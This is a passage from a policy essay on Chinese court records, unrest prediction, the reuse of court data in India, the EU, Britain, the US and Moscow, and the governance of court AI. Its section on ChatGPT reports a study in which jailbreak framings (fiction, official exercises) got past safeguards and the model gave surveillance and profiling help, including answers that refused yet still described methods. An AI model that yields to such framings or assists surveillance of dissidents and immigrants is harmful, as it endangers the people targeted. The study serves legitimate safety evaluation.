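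The number of administrative cases, in which people sue the government, fell by more than 99 percent on the site, though it still had plenty of loan disputes. Courts sometimes post judgments a few months late, but that cannot explain so large a fall. Administrative cases are the ones an outsider studying unrest would most want to read.

Some of the reasons for publishing less are understandable. One young man lost a job offer when an employer looked up his case, and businesses complained that old judgments made it hard to borrow. *Legal Experts Call for China Court Records System to Be Improved* (Wu, 2023) reports that the causes listed by Huang Qihui, an administrative law scholar at Wuhan University, included judges' workload, litigants' privacy, local governments' wish to protect their image, and embarrassment when courts in different regions decide similar cases differently. Hiding names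 more carefully would address the privacy complaints but not the embarrassment over inconsistent rulings.

Publication has since partly recovered. Courts put 8.1 million new judgments online in the first eleven months of 2024, 67 percent more than a year earlier (Global Times, *Over 8.1 million new judgment documents published online in Jan-Nov in 2024*, 2024). In 2025 they put 10.98 million online and concluded 36.2 million matters, a ratio of about 30 percent. The rate of compliance is higher than that because many of those matters, such as mediated disputes, never had to go online.

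The totals do not show whether courts resumed publishing the sensitive categories. In January 2024 the president of the Supreme People's Court said courts should publish all rulings that can educate the public or promote the rule of law, according to China Daily's *Courts reform 'can help educate public'* (2024). A ruling that a county illegally demolished a house could meet that test, but a court that wanted to withhold it could easily decide otherwise.

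### What outsiders lost and the courts kept

While the public site was shrinking, the Supreme People's Court was building a more complete database for court staff. China Justice Observer's *SPC Launches Nationwide Judgments Database for Court Staff* (2024) describes the notice of 1 November 2023 that set it up. The database was due to open in January 2024, and only court staff can search it, through the courts' internal network. It includes the final stamped version of every judgment, ruling and decision since January 2021, as well as settlement documents, which courts mostly keep off the public site. Its coverage begins close to when public access began to decline.

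Judges need such a database so that a judge in Tibet, for example, can find out how courts in Shaanxi decide similar cases. The old site was a poor tool for that if most cases were missing. In February 2024, the public got a much smaller library of cases that the Supreme People's Court had vetted as useful guides. It opened with 3,711 cases, 187 of them about enforcement, according to Mondaq's *The People's Court Case Database Is Open to the Public*, and had grown to about 5,300 by the time of the 2026 work report. Lawyers can use it to learn how the court wants judges to handle an unpaid wage claim, but not to find out how often workers like Wang win and collect nothing.

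Outsiders therefore lost the means to check official claims about the courts. Congrui Qiao (2025) notes in *The Juridification of Government Accountability in China* that people who challenged government conduct won nearly a quarter of their cases in 2019, four times the share in 2010. The site had 854 administrative judgments for 2022, too few to show outsiders whether that trend had continued. Researchers also can't easily study how courts punish petitioners. Because scholars had kept copies of the deleted records, the deletions did provide a rough guide to what worries officials.

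The state has kept nearly all court records, but not in one place. The internal database leaves out cases with classified or sensitive information, which stay in the files of the court that heard them. A judge in another province may therefore be unable to find the cases that would matter most for predicting unrest. Under the notice, police and Party officials have no access to the database, although a court could still send them material in other ways.

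The removals could also weaken the courts' own software. The Supreme People's Court trained its language model partly on published judgments. If a later version is trained on what is on the site today, its training data will include many loan contract cases but almost no lawsuits against local governments.

### Results from unrest forecasting

Researchers elsewhere have publicly tested forecasts of unrest, mostly for places rather than people. A team led from Virginia Tech developed the best-known early system, EMBERS, under an American intelligence research programme. From November 2012 it used tweets, news, blogs and economic data to forecast civil unrest in ten Latin American countries. MITRE, a separate non-profit organisation, compared the forecasts with events that the press later reported. *"Beating the News" with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan et al., 2014) reports that the system forecast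 the rise and fall in incidents during Brazil's protests of June 2013. Because EMBERS made its forecasts before the events, this result is much stronger evidence of predictive ability than a model's fit to past data.

EMBERS had an easier task than a Chinese court would. If a big city has a protest on 60 days out of 100, someone who predicts a protest every day will be right 60 percent of the time. A court that predicted trouble from every lawsuit would be right less than 1 percent of the time. Some of EMBERS's forecasts also relied on people announcing protests in advance, with a date and a meeting place. Chinese censors remove such announcements, and wage claims would rarely contain them.

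VIEWS, a newer system run from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, forecasts deaths in armed conflict for countries and small squares of territory, for each month up to three years ahead. A region at war this month will probably be at war next month, so a forecast of "no change" can score very well. The organisers therefore held a competition to predict changes in violence in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. A combination of all the entries did better than the average entry. Such forecasts are useful to an aid agency deciding where to store food, but they don't identify which individuals will start a riot.

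Attempts to predict individual lives have gone worse. In 2020 Salganik and colleagues published the results of a contest to predict six outcomes for American families, including whether a family would face eviction. The 160 teams had thousands of facts about the families, collected over many years. The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in children's school grades and in families' material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four facts about each family did almost as well. The teams had far richer data on these families than a court has on Wang, and most of the outcomes were more common than a protest.

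*Against Predictive Optimization*, by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, uses such results to make a general argument against systems that predict what individuals will do and base decisions about them on the prediction. It lists seven recurring flaws, including a mismatch between what officials want to know and what the data measure, populations that change after training, limits to how predictable people are, and decisions that nobody can contest. Petition scores appear to have all four of these. The paper concludes that developers should have to show that their system avoids all seven flaws before anyone uses it.

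Defenders of prediction can reply that court leaders already make forecasts from hunches and gossip, and that a model at least applies the same rule to everyone. This reply has some force in Jiangxi, where filing clerks used to pick out sensitive cases haphazardly. It is weaker once other offices can see a person's score, because they would never have learned of a clerk's hunch.

The paper's most useful objection for courts is that predicting an outcome does not show what to do about it. A court leader cannot learn from a score of 20 percent whether money, an apology or a faster hearing would help Wang. The most obvious remedy needs no forecast, because the court already knows that it awarded him 30,000 yuan and that he has received nothing. In 2025, Chinese courts gave 850 million yuan in relief to 38,000 people in hardship, about 22,000 yuan each. They could decide who gets it based on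 who is unpaid and poor, so that people too timid to petition would have the same chance as others.

### What language models change

When Zuo and Wang wrote in 2020, software could easily extract plain facts from a judgment, such as whether a party had a lawyer, but researchers still read and counted claims, evidence and reasoning by hand. Language models have largely removed the need for that manual work. A court can now use software to search every complaint, transcript and recording in the province for signs of anger, despair or organisation, and the cost is no longer a major obstacle.

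More text may well help the model catch a larger share of the real cases and flag a smaller share of the harmless ones, but still only 200 cases in 100,000 lead to trouble. Even a program that caught 80 percent of the real cases and wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the harmless ones would be wrong in about 86 percent of its alerts.

The base rate depends on which cases the court looks at. Suppose a language model finds the 1,000 cases in which at least ten claimants have a judgment, have received nothing and have petitioned before, and 50 of these lead to trouble, a base rate of 5 percent. The original model, with its 80 percent catch rate and 5 percent false-flag rate, would be right in nearly half of its alerts in this group. This is the best statistical case for using court records. But most of the gain comes from selecting the group, which a clerk could do with an ordinary database query,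 and 150 of the 200 cases that lead to trouble lie outside it.

Language models also make it easier to test a forecast. A court could give a model 100,000 old files exactly as they stood on the day of filing, have it score each one, and compare the scores with what happened. A test on 10,000 files would include only about 20 cases in which the predicted event occurred, too few to judge the forecast's accuracy well. The court would have to leave out any dispute that reached the news, because the model's training data may include the outcome. The labels would still record who complained, and the files would still leave out the people whom the court turned away.

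The most reliable sign of coming unrest that a language model could find in a transcript is a plain statement of intent. If a claimant tells the judge that he and eleven others will be outside the city government on Monday, the model only has to detect that sentence. But he may say it to get the judge to take his case more seriously. Once claimants learn that the police might read the transcript, some will stop making such statements, and others, having heard that petitioners get paid, will make them without meaning it.

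## Reuse of court records outside China

Claimants in China have reason to be careful about what they say in court because the same Party committees coordinate the judges and the police. The reuse of court records is also a risk in countries with independent courts, since no step between a complaint and an alert requires a ruling party. Any government that keeps digital files can link them to other records, give new users access to them, train a model on them, or send an officer to wait outside the courtroom.

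Governments outside China have taken or authorised all of these steps, mostly to deal with crime or migration. Policing in Moscow comes closest to Chinese stability maintenance, but it has relied on cameras and photographs, with little visible use of court records.

| Place | What the data were for | New reader | What allowed the change | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Trying criminal cases | Police, prisons, forensic laboratories | Cabinet decision and budget | Ordinary crime |
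| European Union | Informing courts of past convictions | Officials screening people at the border | Amended EU regulation | Migration control |
| England and Wales | Recording convictions, supervising offenders | Government statisticians | Data-sharing agreements | Violent crime |
| United States | Scheduling immigration hearings | Agents making arrests | Agency policy | Migration control |
| Moscow | Catching criminals on camera | Police looking for protesters | Broadly worded general laws | Political |

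### India's shared platform

India's Interoperable Criminal Justice System serves much the same purpose as Shanghai's 206 System but does not produce risk scores. The Press Information Bureau's official factsheet *Interoperable Criminal Justice System* (2022) describes one platform on which courts, police, jails and forensic laboratories exchange data. The idea came from the e-Committee of India's Supreme Court, which oversees the computerisation of the courts. The Home Ministry runs the project through its National Crime Records Bureau.

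Judges had an ordinary reason to want access to prison and laboratory data. With it, they would not have to postpone a hearing because nobody knew which jail held the accused or whether the blood test was ready.

In the first phase, officials got each agency's system working and made the records searchable. The government then approved a second phase costing 33.75 billion rupees between 2022 and 2026. According to Deccan Herald's *Modi govt approves Rs 3,375 crore for Phase II of ICJS project*, the second phase follows the principle of "one data, one entry". A name that an officer types at a police station should later appear in the court's and then the prison's files, along with any mistake in it. Corrections could be shared the same way, so the police might learn of an acquittal they would otherwise have missed.

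The second phase was also meant to bring in technologies including AI, language processing and face recognition, according to an evaluation by the Indian Institute of Public Administration (IIPA). The ministry's objectives, which appear in India Education Diary's *Ministry of Home Affairs Enhances Integration and Digitization of Justice System*, include new technologies for "smart policing". These are funded plans, but they are weak evidence that Indian police use court files to make predictions.

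The platform is being rolled out across the country, but less completely than planned. The Wire's *All Procedures Under New Criminal Laws to Be Recorded Digitally* reports that Indian courts were electronically receiving only 46 percent of first information reports, the documents police use to open a case. The link between police and courts was not yet working as designed for the rest.

The platform covers criminal cases, so it would exclude a wage claim like Wang Jun's but include a police accusation of rioting against a protester. That accusation could reach several agencies before any judge had heard the evidence. None of these accounts describes police using the platform against protesters, but the police could do so without adding a new connection.

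### The EU's register of convictions

Since 2012, EU countries have shared criminal convictions through the European Criminal Records Information System (ECRIS). A judge in Lyon can use it to check whether a defendant has been convicted in Milan. This works well for EU citizens, because each citizen's home country collects the convictions that courts elsewhere in the EU hand down. No EU country does this for non-EU citizens, so if the defendant is Brazilian, the judge might have to ask every member country. The Council of the EU attributes a 2019 reform to the lack of an efficient way to handle such cases.

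*Regulation (EU) 2019/816* (2019) set up ECRIS-TCN, a central index of convicted people from outside the EU ("third-country nationals"). Officials can use it to find out which member states hold conviction records on a person, but must then ask those states for the details.

The index was built to help criminal courts. Since 12 June 2026, under a 2024 amendment, the law has also provided for its use in screening people from outside the EU at the external borders. An entry in the index can now affect how officials treat someone who has just arrived.

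The EU made this change in published legislation with a start date, so it isn't function creep in Koops's sense. However, public scrutiny was lopsided because almost nobody in the register could vote for the legislators who widened its use.

On the same day, the EU opened a search portal for its border and police databases. Euro Weekly News' *A major EU border system goes live today* (2026) cites the European Commission as saying that the portal links ECRIS-TCN with the systems for visas, asylum claims, border crossings and police alerts. It is meant to help officials find existing information without creating more. Easier searching also reduces the practical obscurity of those records.

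In June 2026, however, seven years after the law that created the conviction register, the convictions still had to be loaded into it. Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability* (2026) lists this among the remaining tasks of eu-LISA, the agency that runs the databases. In its report on 2025, eu-LISA had also described the register as work in progress. The legal permission to consult the register at the border therefore came before it was ready.

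### Predicting serious violence in England and Wales

In 2021 the British prime minister asked the Ministry of Justice whether sharing more data between the police and the probation service would improve forecasts of serious violence by people on probation. The results appeared in December 2025 in *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick et al., 2025).

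Researchers studied 274,811 people who had a conviction and a completed risk assessment before 2015. They combined records from probation, prisons, the Police National Computer and two local police forces to produce more than 1,500 variables. The model could use only what officials knew at the start of 2015, and the researchers then checked who was convicted of serious violence over the next nine years. This is a far better test than any published for a Chinese warning system.

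About 4.2 percent of the group committed such an offence, roughly twenty times the rate in the hypothetical Chinese province. Even so, the model was right about only one in five of the men it flagged and one in fifteen of the women. When tested on new data, it classified 93.5 percent of men correctly, whereas flagging nobody would have been correct for about 95.5 percent. The published figures also imply that, on the data used to build it, the model flagged fewer than 4 percent of the men and identified fewer than a fifth of those who went on to commit serious violence.

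Newer methods improved the forecast little. On the study's main measure, where random guessing scores about 0.045 for men, the researchers' preferred model scored 0.139 and an ordinary logistic regression 0.137. Past offending and age contributed most to the forecast, and recorded violence in prison was the most precise warning sign for men. The researchers found no sign that local police data significantly improved the forecast, but they had such data for only about 8 percent of the group. Psychiatric problems and employment history were also weak predictors, perhaps because probation staff had recorded them poorly.

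Outsiders learned of the project through freedom of information requests. In its reply to one, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), the Ministry of Justice described a research-only pilot that would not affect anyone's path through the justice system, and said there were no plans to give predictions to the police. The civil liberties group Statewatch later published the documents, and on 8 April 2025 the Guardian ran the story under a headline about predicting who was most likely to kill.

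Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* cited references to "future operationalisation" and reported that Greater Manchester Police's data-sharing agreement covered between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people. The ministry told Computer Weekly, for *UK MoJ crime prediction algorithms raise serious concerns*, that it had used only data on people with at least one conviction. Both accounts can be accurate, because an agreement can permit the transfer of more data than a model uses. People who had reported a crime would still have good reason to object to the agreement.

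The ministry said that it would not build an operational tool from this project, but that the findings might inform other tools. Setchi and colleagues recommend adding prison incidents to the predictors that probation staff already use. Those predictors are part of the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which is based partly on the same criminal records and received much less attention than the "murder prediction" story. According to Computer Weekly, staff used OASys to complete 9,420 reoffending assessments in one week of January 2025. The scores affect decisions about bail, sentencing and the type of prison. An official evaluation in 2015 found them less accurate for Black and mixed-race offenders than for white offenders.

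The research project had no direct effect on the people in its data, but OASys affects more than a thousand people a day. By May 2026 the ministry was also presenting a new programme to connect criminal justice data, according to *Interoperability in justice and public safety* (2026) by techUK, the technology industry's trade body.

### Arrests at American immigration courts

Wang's court file lists the time and place of his next hearing so that he turns up, but this routine entry might be all an officer needs to find him.

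US immigration courts decide whether the government may deport someone. They are part of the Justice Department, so their judges work for the executive branch and lack the independence of federal judges. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations, used to make few arrests at these courts. Sundaram (2026), in *US judge in NY indefinitely blocks ICE from making arrests*, reports that under President Biden agents could arrest people there only in exceptional circumstances, such as a threat to national security or an imminent risk of violence.

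In May 2025, ICE asked the government's lawyers to give its officers at least two days to plan each arrest, along with the exact courtroom and estimated hearing time. The courts would get a day's notice, according to a news report summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE arrests and detains noncitizens attending immigration court hearings*. ICE also confirmed that its lawyers were asking judges to dismiss pending cases so that it could begin expedited removal, a faster procedure without the usual hearing. Someone who came to court to argue for the right to stay could learn that the government wanted to drop the case, then find agents waiting in the corridor.

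ICE officers used immigration court hearing times to detain people before a judge had decided their cases. The government's lawyers had those times in order to attend and argue the cases, so the officers were using them for a different purpose. ICE could argue otherwise, because immigration courts exist to decide who must leave and the government already had the hearing times.

Arresting people at court is practical for ICE because officers know where they will be and security staff have usually checked them for weapons. But the arrests harm the courts by making others afraid to obey a summons, which is why American officials had long avoided them. A judge can then order the deportation of people who stay away.

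Two New York organisations, African Communities Together and The Door, sued over the arrests, which the government defended for months by citing a May 2025 ICE memo on courthouses. In March 2026 the government's lawyers admitted to the judge, P. Kevin Castel, that the memo did not apply to immigration courts (Michigan Public, 2026). They blamed ICE for what they called a "regrettable error", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Blames ICE for 'Regrettable Error' in Immigration Suit* (2026).

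Castel put most arrests at New York's immigration courts on hold in May. In June a federal judge in California also blocked them, ruling that the policy violated a federal statute, according to ABC News' *Judge blocks Trump administration from arresting migrants at immigration courts* (2026). *ICE Flouting Federal Judge's Order to Stop Arresting Immigrants* (Hurowitz, 2026) reported on 1 July that ICE was still arresting people at New York courts. On 30 September Castel struck down the 2025 policy for immigration courts. He criticised ICE for preferring "unfettered discretion" without explaining why that was better than the earlier limits. The ruling covers immigration courts nationwide, according to *Federal agents forbidden by judge from arresting immigrants at court hearings* (Jones, 2026).

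ICE detained people at court using the room numbers of their hearings, without a model, risk score or linked database. A government that wanted to detain petitioners could do the same with a Chinese court's hearing schedule, and fewer people would probably sue as a result.

### Moscow's cameras and the people on its lists

Russian police have gone further in acting on political predictions about individuals, and Russia is not a one-party state. Several parties compete in its elections, though on terms the Kremlin controls.

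Moscow's authorities said their face recognition cameras were for catching criminals. By August 2023, OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, had counted at least 595 cases in which the authorities used the technology against dissenters (*Stalker state*, 2023). In 141 of these cases, police detained people preventively, before they had done anything. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and all but one understood from officers that face recognition had flagged them (*Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, republished in The Anglo-Celt). At least 14 heard officials mention a system called Sfera. Police made such stops on holidays when the authorities expected protests, and after the announcement of a mass draft in September 2022.

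Watch lists like these could draw on court records, since Russian courts regularly convict protesters. But as in Xinjiang, police did not need court records to detain people preemptively. The International Press Institute's *Russia facial recognition software used to target journalists* describes Pyotr Ivanov, a journalist passing through Moscow on Russia's national day. He had no criminal record or unpaid fines and had not been to any recent protest. The officers who held him for several hours did not know why the system had flagged him.

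The system's purpose kept expanding. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) describes how metro cameras flagged a man who had taken part in a protest, and police then tried to give him call-up papers. OVD-Info reported plans to add facial recognition to border cameras. The counts date from 2022 and 2023, so the scale in late 2026 is uncertain.

The best legal evidence comes from *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a European Court of Human Rights case. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin online, and a week later they arrested him in the metro. A Russian court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of a demonstration. The European court held that the use of face recognition to identify, find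 and arrest him had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russian law let police process biometric data in connection with the administration of justice, a condition so broad that it set almost no limit. The judges called for detailed rules on when police may use the technology and strong safeguards against abuse.

### Which safeguards changed the outcome

An independent court changed the outcome in the United States. The September ruling came sixteen months after the arrests began, and agents reportedly kept arresting people after Castel's first order. His reasoning also leaves ICE room to try again with a better explanation. Still, ICE lost its policy, and no Chinese or Russian court has taken a policy away from a security service in any of the cases described here.

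It mattered that the judge and the agency belonged to different branches of government, because immigration judges could not have struck down a policy of the administration they work for. In Russia, a Moscow court ruled in 2020 that the city's system did not violate privacy and dismissed activists' attempt to ban it at protests (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2021). Glukhin won in Strasbourg in 2023, but Russia had already left the European human rights system, so nobody could make Moscow change anything.

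The lawsuit in New York also revealed facts that disclosure law had not. Because lawyers have a duty not to mislead a judge, the public learned that the memo cited for the arrests did not cover them. Groups that requested the government's records on the arrests under disclosure law had to sue for them in October 2025, according to the American Immigration Council, one of the plaintiffs.

The British Ministry of Justice's 2023 reply to a disclosure request included a data protection assessment, a timeline and the police data agreement, which is more than outsiders have for any Chinese warning system. A year later the ministry refused to answer most of a similar request because too little had changed. Its second *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* reply (2024) did reveal that nobody had carried out an internal review of the project, and disclosure law can't make officials write one.

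The effect of press coverage is harder to establish. The Guardian's story probably did not stop Britain from building a murder predictor, because the ministry had called the work research-only some seventeen months earlier. The coverage made the project widely known and probably made it harder to put into use quietly. In Russia, reporters and monitors documented hundreds of cases while the authorities extended the system. Publicity has an effect only when someone with power, such as a voter, a minister or a judge, cares about it.

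In Britain, a less well-known safeguard was the set of rules on how long police could keep records. The rules required the two police forces to delete old records, which was the main reason they could supply far less data than the researchers expected. Deletion prevented reuse without a lawsuit, a journalist or a well-meaning official. The lack of data understandably frustrated the researchers, because studying rare crimes takes many years of records. They suggest letting police keep anonymised copies for research only, which would help the research but remove the one limit that didn't depend on anyone's promise about future use.

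Legislation in the EU widened the reuse of court records, but it also made public who the new readers were and when they could start. Indians can find out much less about who may search their shared platform, because its second phase came from a Cabinet decision and a budget rather than legislation. Neither system's delays count as a safeguard, because India's courts will presumably take in more than 46 percent of police reports in time, and eu-LISA will load its register.

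People can only challenge a use that they know about. Immigrants whom ICE arrested outside a courtroom knew at once what had happened, and organisations could sue on their behalf. No comparable event alerted the 274,811 people in the British study. Glukhin suspected face recognition because police had found him so quickly, but he could not prove it, and Russian law did not require officers to record its use. The judges in Strasbourg accepted the inference because the government offered no other explanation of how the police had identified him.

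## Governing court AI as a dual-use technology

Judges in Strasbourg and New York ruled against official reuse of data only after officers had detained people. Governments, courts and companies could act earlier by controlling the software, the data or the sale. One approach is to treat court AI as a dual-use technology, a term with two meanings.

### Two meanings of dual-use

Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force* quotes the European Union's 2021 definition of dual-use goods in export law, which covers items, software and technology that "can be used for both civil and military purposes". Officials keep a list of these items, such as machine tools that can cut parts for cars or missiles, and a company may need a licence to sell one abroad.

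The broader meaning of "dual-use" does not depend on a list. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) describes a dual-use technology in this sense as one with a primary purpose that is good, or at least not bad, and a potentially harmful secondary use that its developers did not intend. Court AI fits this meaning much better than the narrower one. Software that drafts judgments about unpaid wages has no obvious military use, but a stability office could use it to identify people who were never paid.

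Even in its broader meaning, "dual-use" implies that the harmful use is an accident. The Supreme People's Court asked Chinese courts to develop early warnings of social governance risk, so some buyers want both uses from the start. The developer's intentions then matter less than what the buyer may do with the product.

### The argument from shared capability

The argument for controlling more than the model has two premises.

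1. Summarising case files and drafting judgments take the same capability as compiling dossiers on litigants.
2. The model cannot see what the person asking wants the answer for.

If the same model capabilities support both legal drafting and compiling dossiers from court records, a control built into the model has to allow both uses or block both. Allowing the drafting while preventing the dossiers also requires controls on the data, the permitted uses and the institutions involved.

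A model that can read case files for a court can also read them for surveillance. To summarize Wang Jun's case for a judge, it has to find the sum he is owed, the dates he worked, the failed search for the firm's assets and the coworkers who signed statements. A dossier on Wang would contain the same facts, so a developer who made the model bad at compiling the dossier would also make it bad at summarizing the case. Forecasting whether Wang will petition is a different task, and a model's skill at drafting is not evidence that it can do this.

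Summarizing a case for a judge requires one file, whereas compiling a dossier on a person requires every file with their identity number, and perhaps their petitions and family registration. Limits on access to records can therefore block dossiers while still allowing summaries, which limits on the model cannot do.

Clerks have always been able to compile dossiers, but the work takes a lot of labour. At 20 minutes per file, clerks would need about 33,000 hours to go through a province's 100,000 new files, or a year's work for eighteen people. If each file came to 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, a single graphics card processing 1,000 tokens a second would finish in twelve days. These speeds are assumptions, but even a tenfold error would leave the machine far cheaper.

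The premise about purpose is too strong because people often tell a model what they want, and the test is what the model does then.

### ChatGPT's answers to surveillance requests

Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, gave ChatGPT 110 surveillance requests in seven categories, including camera networks, profiles of individuals, surveillance code and automated systems that score people. Half were plain requests, and the other 55 were jailbreaks, worded to get around a model's safeguards, for example by claiming that the answer was for a novel or an official safety exercise. Hussain used the public website between March and May 2026, logged out and with a fresh session for each prompt, and read every answer.

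ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests, or 60 percent. Hussain retried the 22 failed requests with a short jailbreak text at the start, and eight of them succeeded. Of the 55 jailbreak requests, 40 succeeded, and 35 of those answers contained neither a legal or ethical caution nor a suggestion for a less intrusive method.

ChatGPT was most helpful with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, answering 11 of 12. Hussain concludes that it did not detect when harmless parts add up to something dangerous. This weakness would matter in a court, where each database has an innocent use and the danger comes from joining them.

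Two answers concerned court records directly. When asked how to profile someone from a name and a city, ChatGPT suggested matching social media accounts and data brokers' listings with public records, including court records. When asked for a way to identify undocumented immigrants from immigration court schedules, it refused, even when the prompt included the jailbreak text, and offered settings for anonymous statistics instead. Hussain counts this among the refusals that came with harmful code, which seems harsh, since a legal aid office might want those statistics.

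Other refusals still included the kind of help they claimed to withhold. One ChatGPT answer began by refusing to help identify or profile dissidents, then described how a government would combine cameras, telephone data and social media to find a protest's organisers. An automatic check that searched only for refusal wording would have marked this answer as safe.

Hussain developed the prompts by trial and error on ChatGPT itself, so the overall success rate of 66 percent does not show how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. The plain and jailbreak requests covered different tasks, so the gap between 60 and 73 percent does not measure how well jailbreaks work. One person judged the answers, although two AI models used as a check agreed with that person at least 84 percent of the time. The study did not compare the answers with web search results. It also included no ordinary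 court tasks, so it cannot show how many legitimate requests a stricter model would refuse.

ChatGPT's answers give mixed support to the argument about purpose. It sometimes recognised a harmful aim and refused, and sometimes helped even when the aim was obvious. But an official need not state any aim. A request to list claimants with unpaid judgments, and everyone who signed a statement for them, could come from the unpaid-wages fund or from the stability office. Better training would not help the model tell the two requests apart, because the words are identical. The premise is true in the only sense the argument needs, which is that a model cannot verify a purpose.

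### The accounts that OpenAI banned

A company that runs a model on its own computers has access to more information than the model does in one conversation, because the company can compare accounts, hours of use and requests made over months. OpenAI has used this information to find people who wanted help with surveillance.

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably based in China, that wrote sales pitches for a tool to monitor social media abroad. According to the pitches, the tool looked for calls to demonstrate about human rights in China and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. One user had ChatGPT debug the tool's code, which mostly named a small model from Meta's open-weight Llama family to do the analysis. OpenAI saw no sign of the tool running on its own models and could not tell whether anyone had used it.

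OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reported that a user, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would have compared transport bookings with police records to warn when people were travelling, but the proposal did not define who counted as high-risk. Another user asked ChatGPT who had organised a petition in Mongolia. It returned only public information, which did not include the organisers' names.

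OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the most informative case on refusals. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The campaign achieved little, and most of the posts OpenAI found had almost no readers. Although ChatGPT refused to plan this campaign, it did edit the user's other reports on operations against dissidents.

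These cases are evidence of what some officials and contractors wanted, but they don't establish that a working system existed. OpenAI describes its 2025 sample as individuals using ChatGPT, not agencies adopting it. None of the tools drew on civil court files. The nearest link to a court is a Chinese security official's reported statement that operators had forged papers from an American county court to get a dissident's posts taken down.

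Controls on data and institutions help only if they can detect something that the model cannot. A court's database can do this by recording who is asking, whether the case is theirs, how many files they open and where the result goes. But the office that runs the database can ignore its own records, so someone outside that office has to be able to check them. How much protection this gives depends on the instrument.

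### Purpose limits and China's data law

A purpose limit bars an office from using data for anything except the job it collected them for. It targets the use of court records to warn of political risk, so on paper it is the most precise instrument available.

Article 6 of the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021) requires the handling of personal data to have a "clear and reasonable purpose" and to relate directly to it. Article 19 limits storage to the shortest time the purpose needs. Article 23 requires an organisation that passes personal data to another to tell the person concerned who will receive the data and why, and to obtain separate consent. Article 33 applies the law to state bodies. Under these rules alone, the court could not give Wang's telephone number to the township's stability office without his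 consent.

Its exceptions undo most of this protection:

- Article 13 removes the need for consent when an office must handle the data to fulfil a statutory duty.
- Article 34 keeps state bodies within their legal powers, which is a real limit. But Chinese authorities have broad duties to keep order, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether forecasting petitions is necessary to them.
- Article 35 lets a state body stay silent if telling the person would impede its duties. This exception fits a secret petition warning almost perfectly.
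- Article 45 withdraws his right to see his data in the same circumstances.

Article 24 lets people refuse decisions that a machine makes alone, but when a system only issues a warning, an official makes the decision. If a state body breaks the law, superior bodies or the data protection authorities are responsible for ordering a correction under Article 68. But a county government, like the township it oversees, has a record on petitions to protect.

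The law would probably stop a supplier from selling litigants' telephone numbers to a debt collector, and it gives courts good grounds to punish a clerk who did so. It would probably not stop officials from reusing such data for official purposes with a superior's approval.

Newer Chinese rules, in force since 1 August 2025, push government departments to share more data. According to Xinhua's *China unveils new regulations on government data sharing* (2025), departments may no longer collect data that they can obtain from one another, and existing platforms must join a national system. China Policy, an advisory firm, reports that the rules forbid departments to add unauthorised conditions and require legal grounds for any refusal to share. The Ministry of Justice counts barriers between departments among a set of "systemic problems", as quoted in Jamestown Foundation's *New Rules Advance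 Data-Based Governance System*. Sharing can spare people from submitting the same certificate to several offices, but under these rules an office that withheld data to protect someone's privacy would have to cite a law to justify it.

These rules concern government departments. Chinese courts are a separate branch of the state, so the rules may not bind them directly. But departments already have some court data. *国务院部门数据共享责任清单*, a list of the data that central departments must share, includes the records of judgment debtors. The national planning agency supplies each debtor's identity number, case number, court and unpaid obligation through an interface that it updates daily.

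European data law also limits the purposes for which data can be used, with exceptions for public security. These exceptions must be based on legislation and be necessary and proportionate, and an independent court can decide whether an official has exceeded one. Legislators can still openly expand the permitted purposes, as they did for the EU's register of convictions.

Separating court data from police data is cruder than a purpose limit but easier to check, because an auditor can see whether the police have an account on the court's database but can't inspect an official's purpose. Criminal files have to pass between police and courts, so the separation would apply only to civil files. A judge could still release a single file on request, for example when a divorce file contains threats. The separation wouldn't stop a township official from getting information by phoning a friend at the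 court, but it would stop the transfer of thousands of names that a forecasting system needs.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI mainly by use, which suits a technology where similar code can serve very different purposes. The Act does not apply to Chinese courts, but testing the Chinese systems against its rules shows what a law of this kind would cover.

Article 5 bans AI that relies solely on a profile or personality assessment to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Petitioning is not a crime, so the ban would not cover forecasts of petitioning, although these are arguably worse than forecasts of crime. It probably would not cover Shanghai's 206 System either, because that system's rating is also based on the act the police allege. The Guizhou Normal University patent comes closest to what Article 5 bans because it assesses personality, but the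 "incidents" it would predict need not be crimes.

The ban on social scoring, also in Article 5, is broader. It covers scores that are based on people's social behaviour or personal characteristics over time and lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. A score that counted Wang's earlier petitions and led police to visit him over a wage claim would probably qualify. Hussain points out, however, that the Act's bans apply to deployed systems and may not cover a chatbot that explains how to build one.

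High-risk uses, the tier below banned ones, carry duties on testing, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. They include AI that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Drafting and similar-case search would normally count as high-risk, while purely administrative help would not. A program that only alerted a court leader to a troublesome litigant would not interpret the law, so it might fall outside this tier, because legislators focused on the threat AI poses to good judgments rather than its use to monitor the parties.

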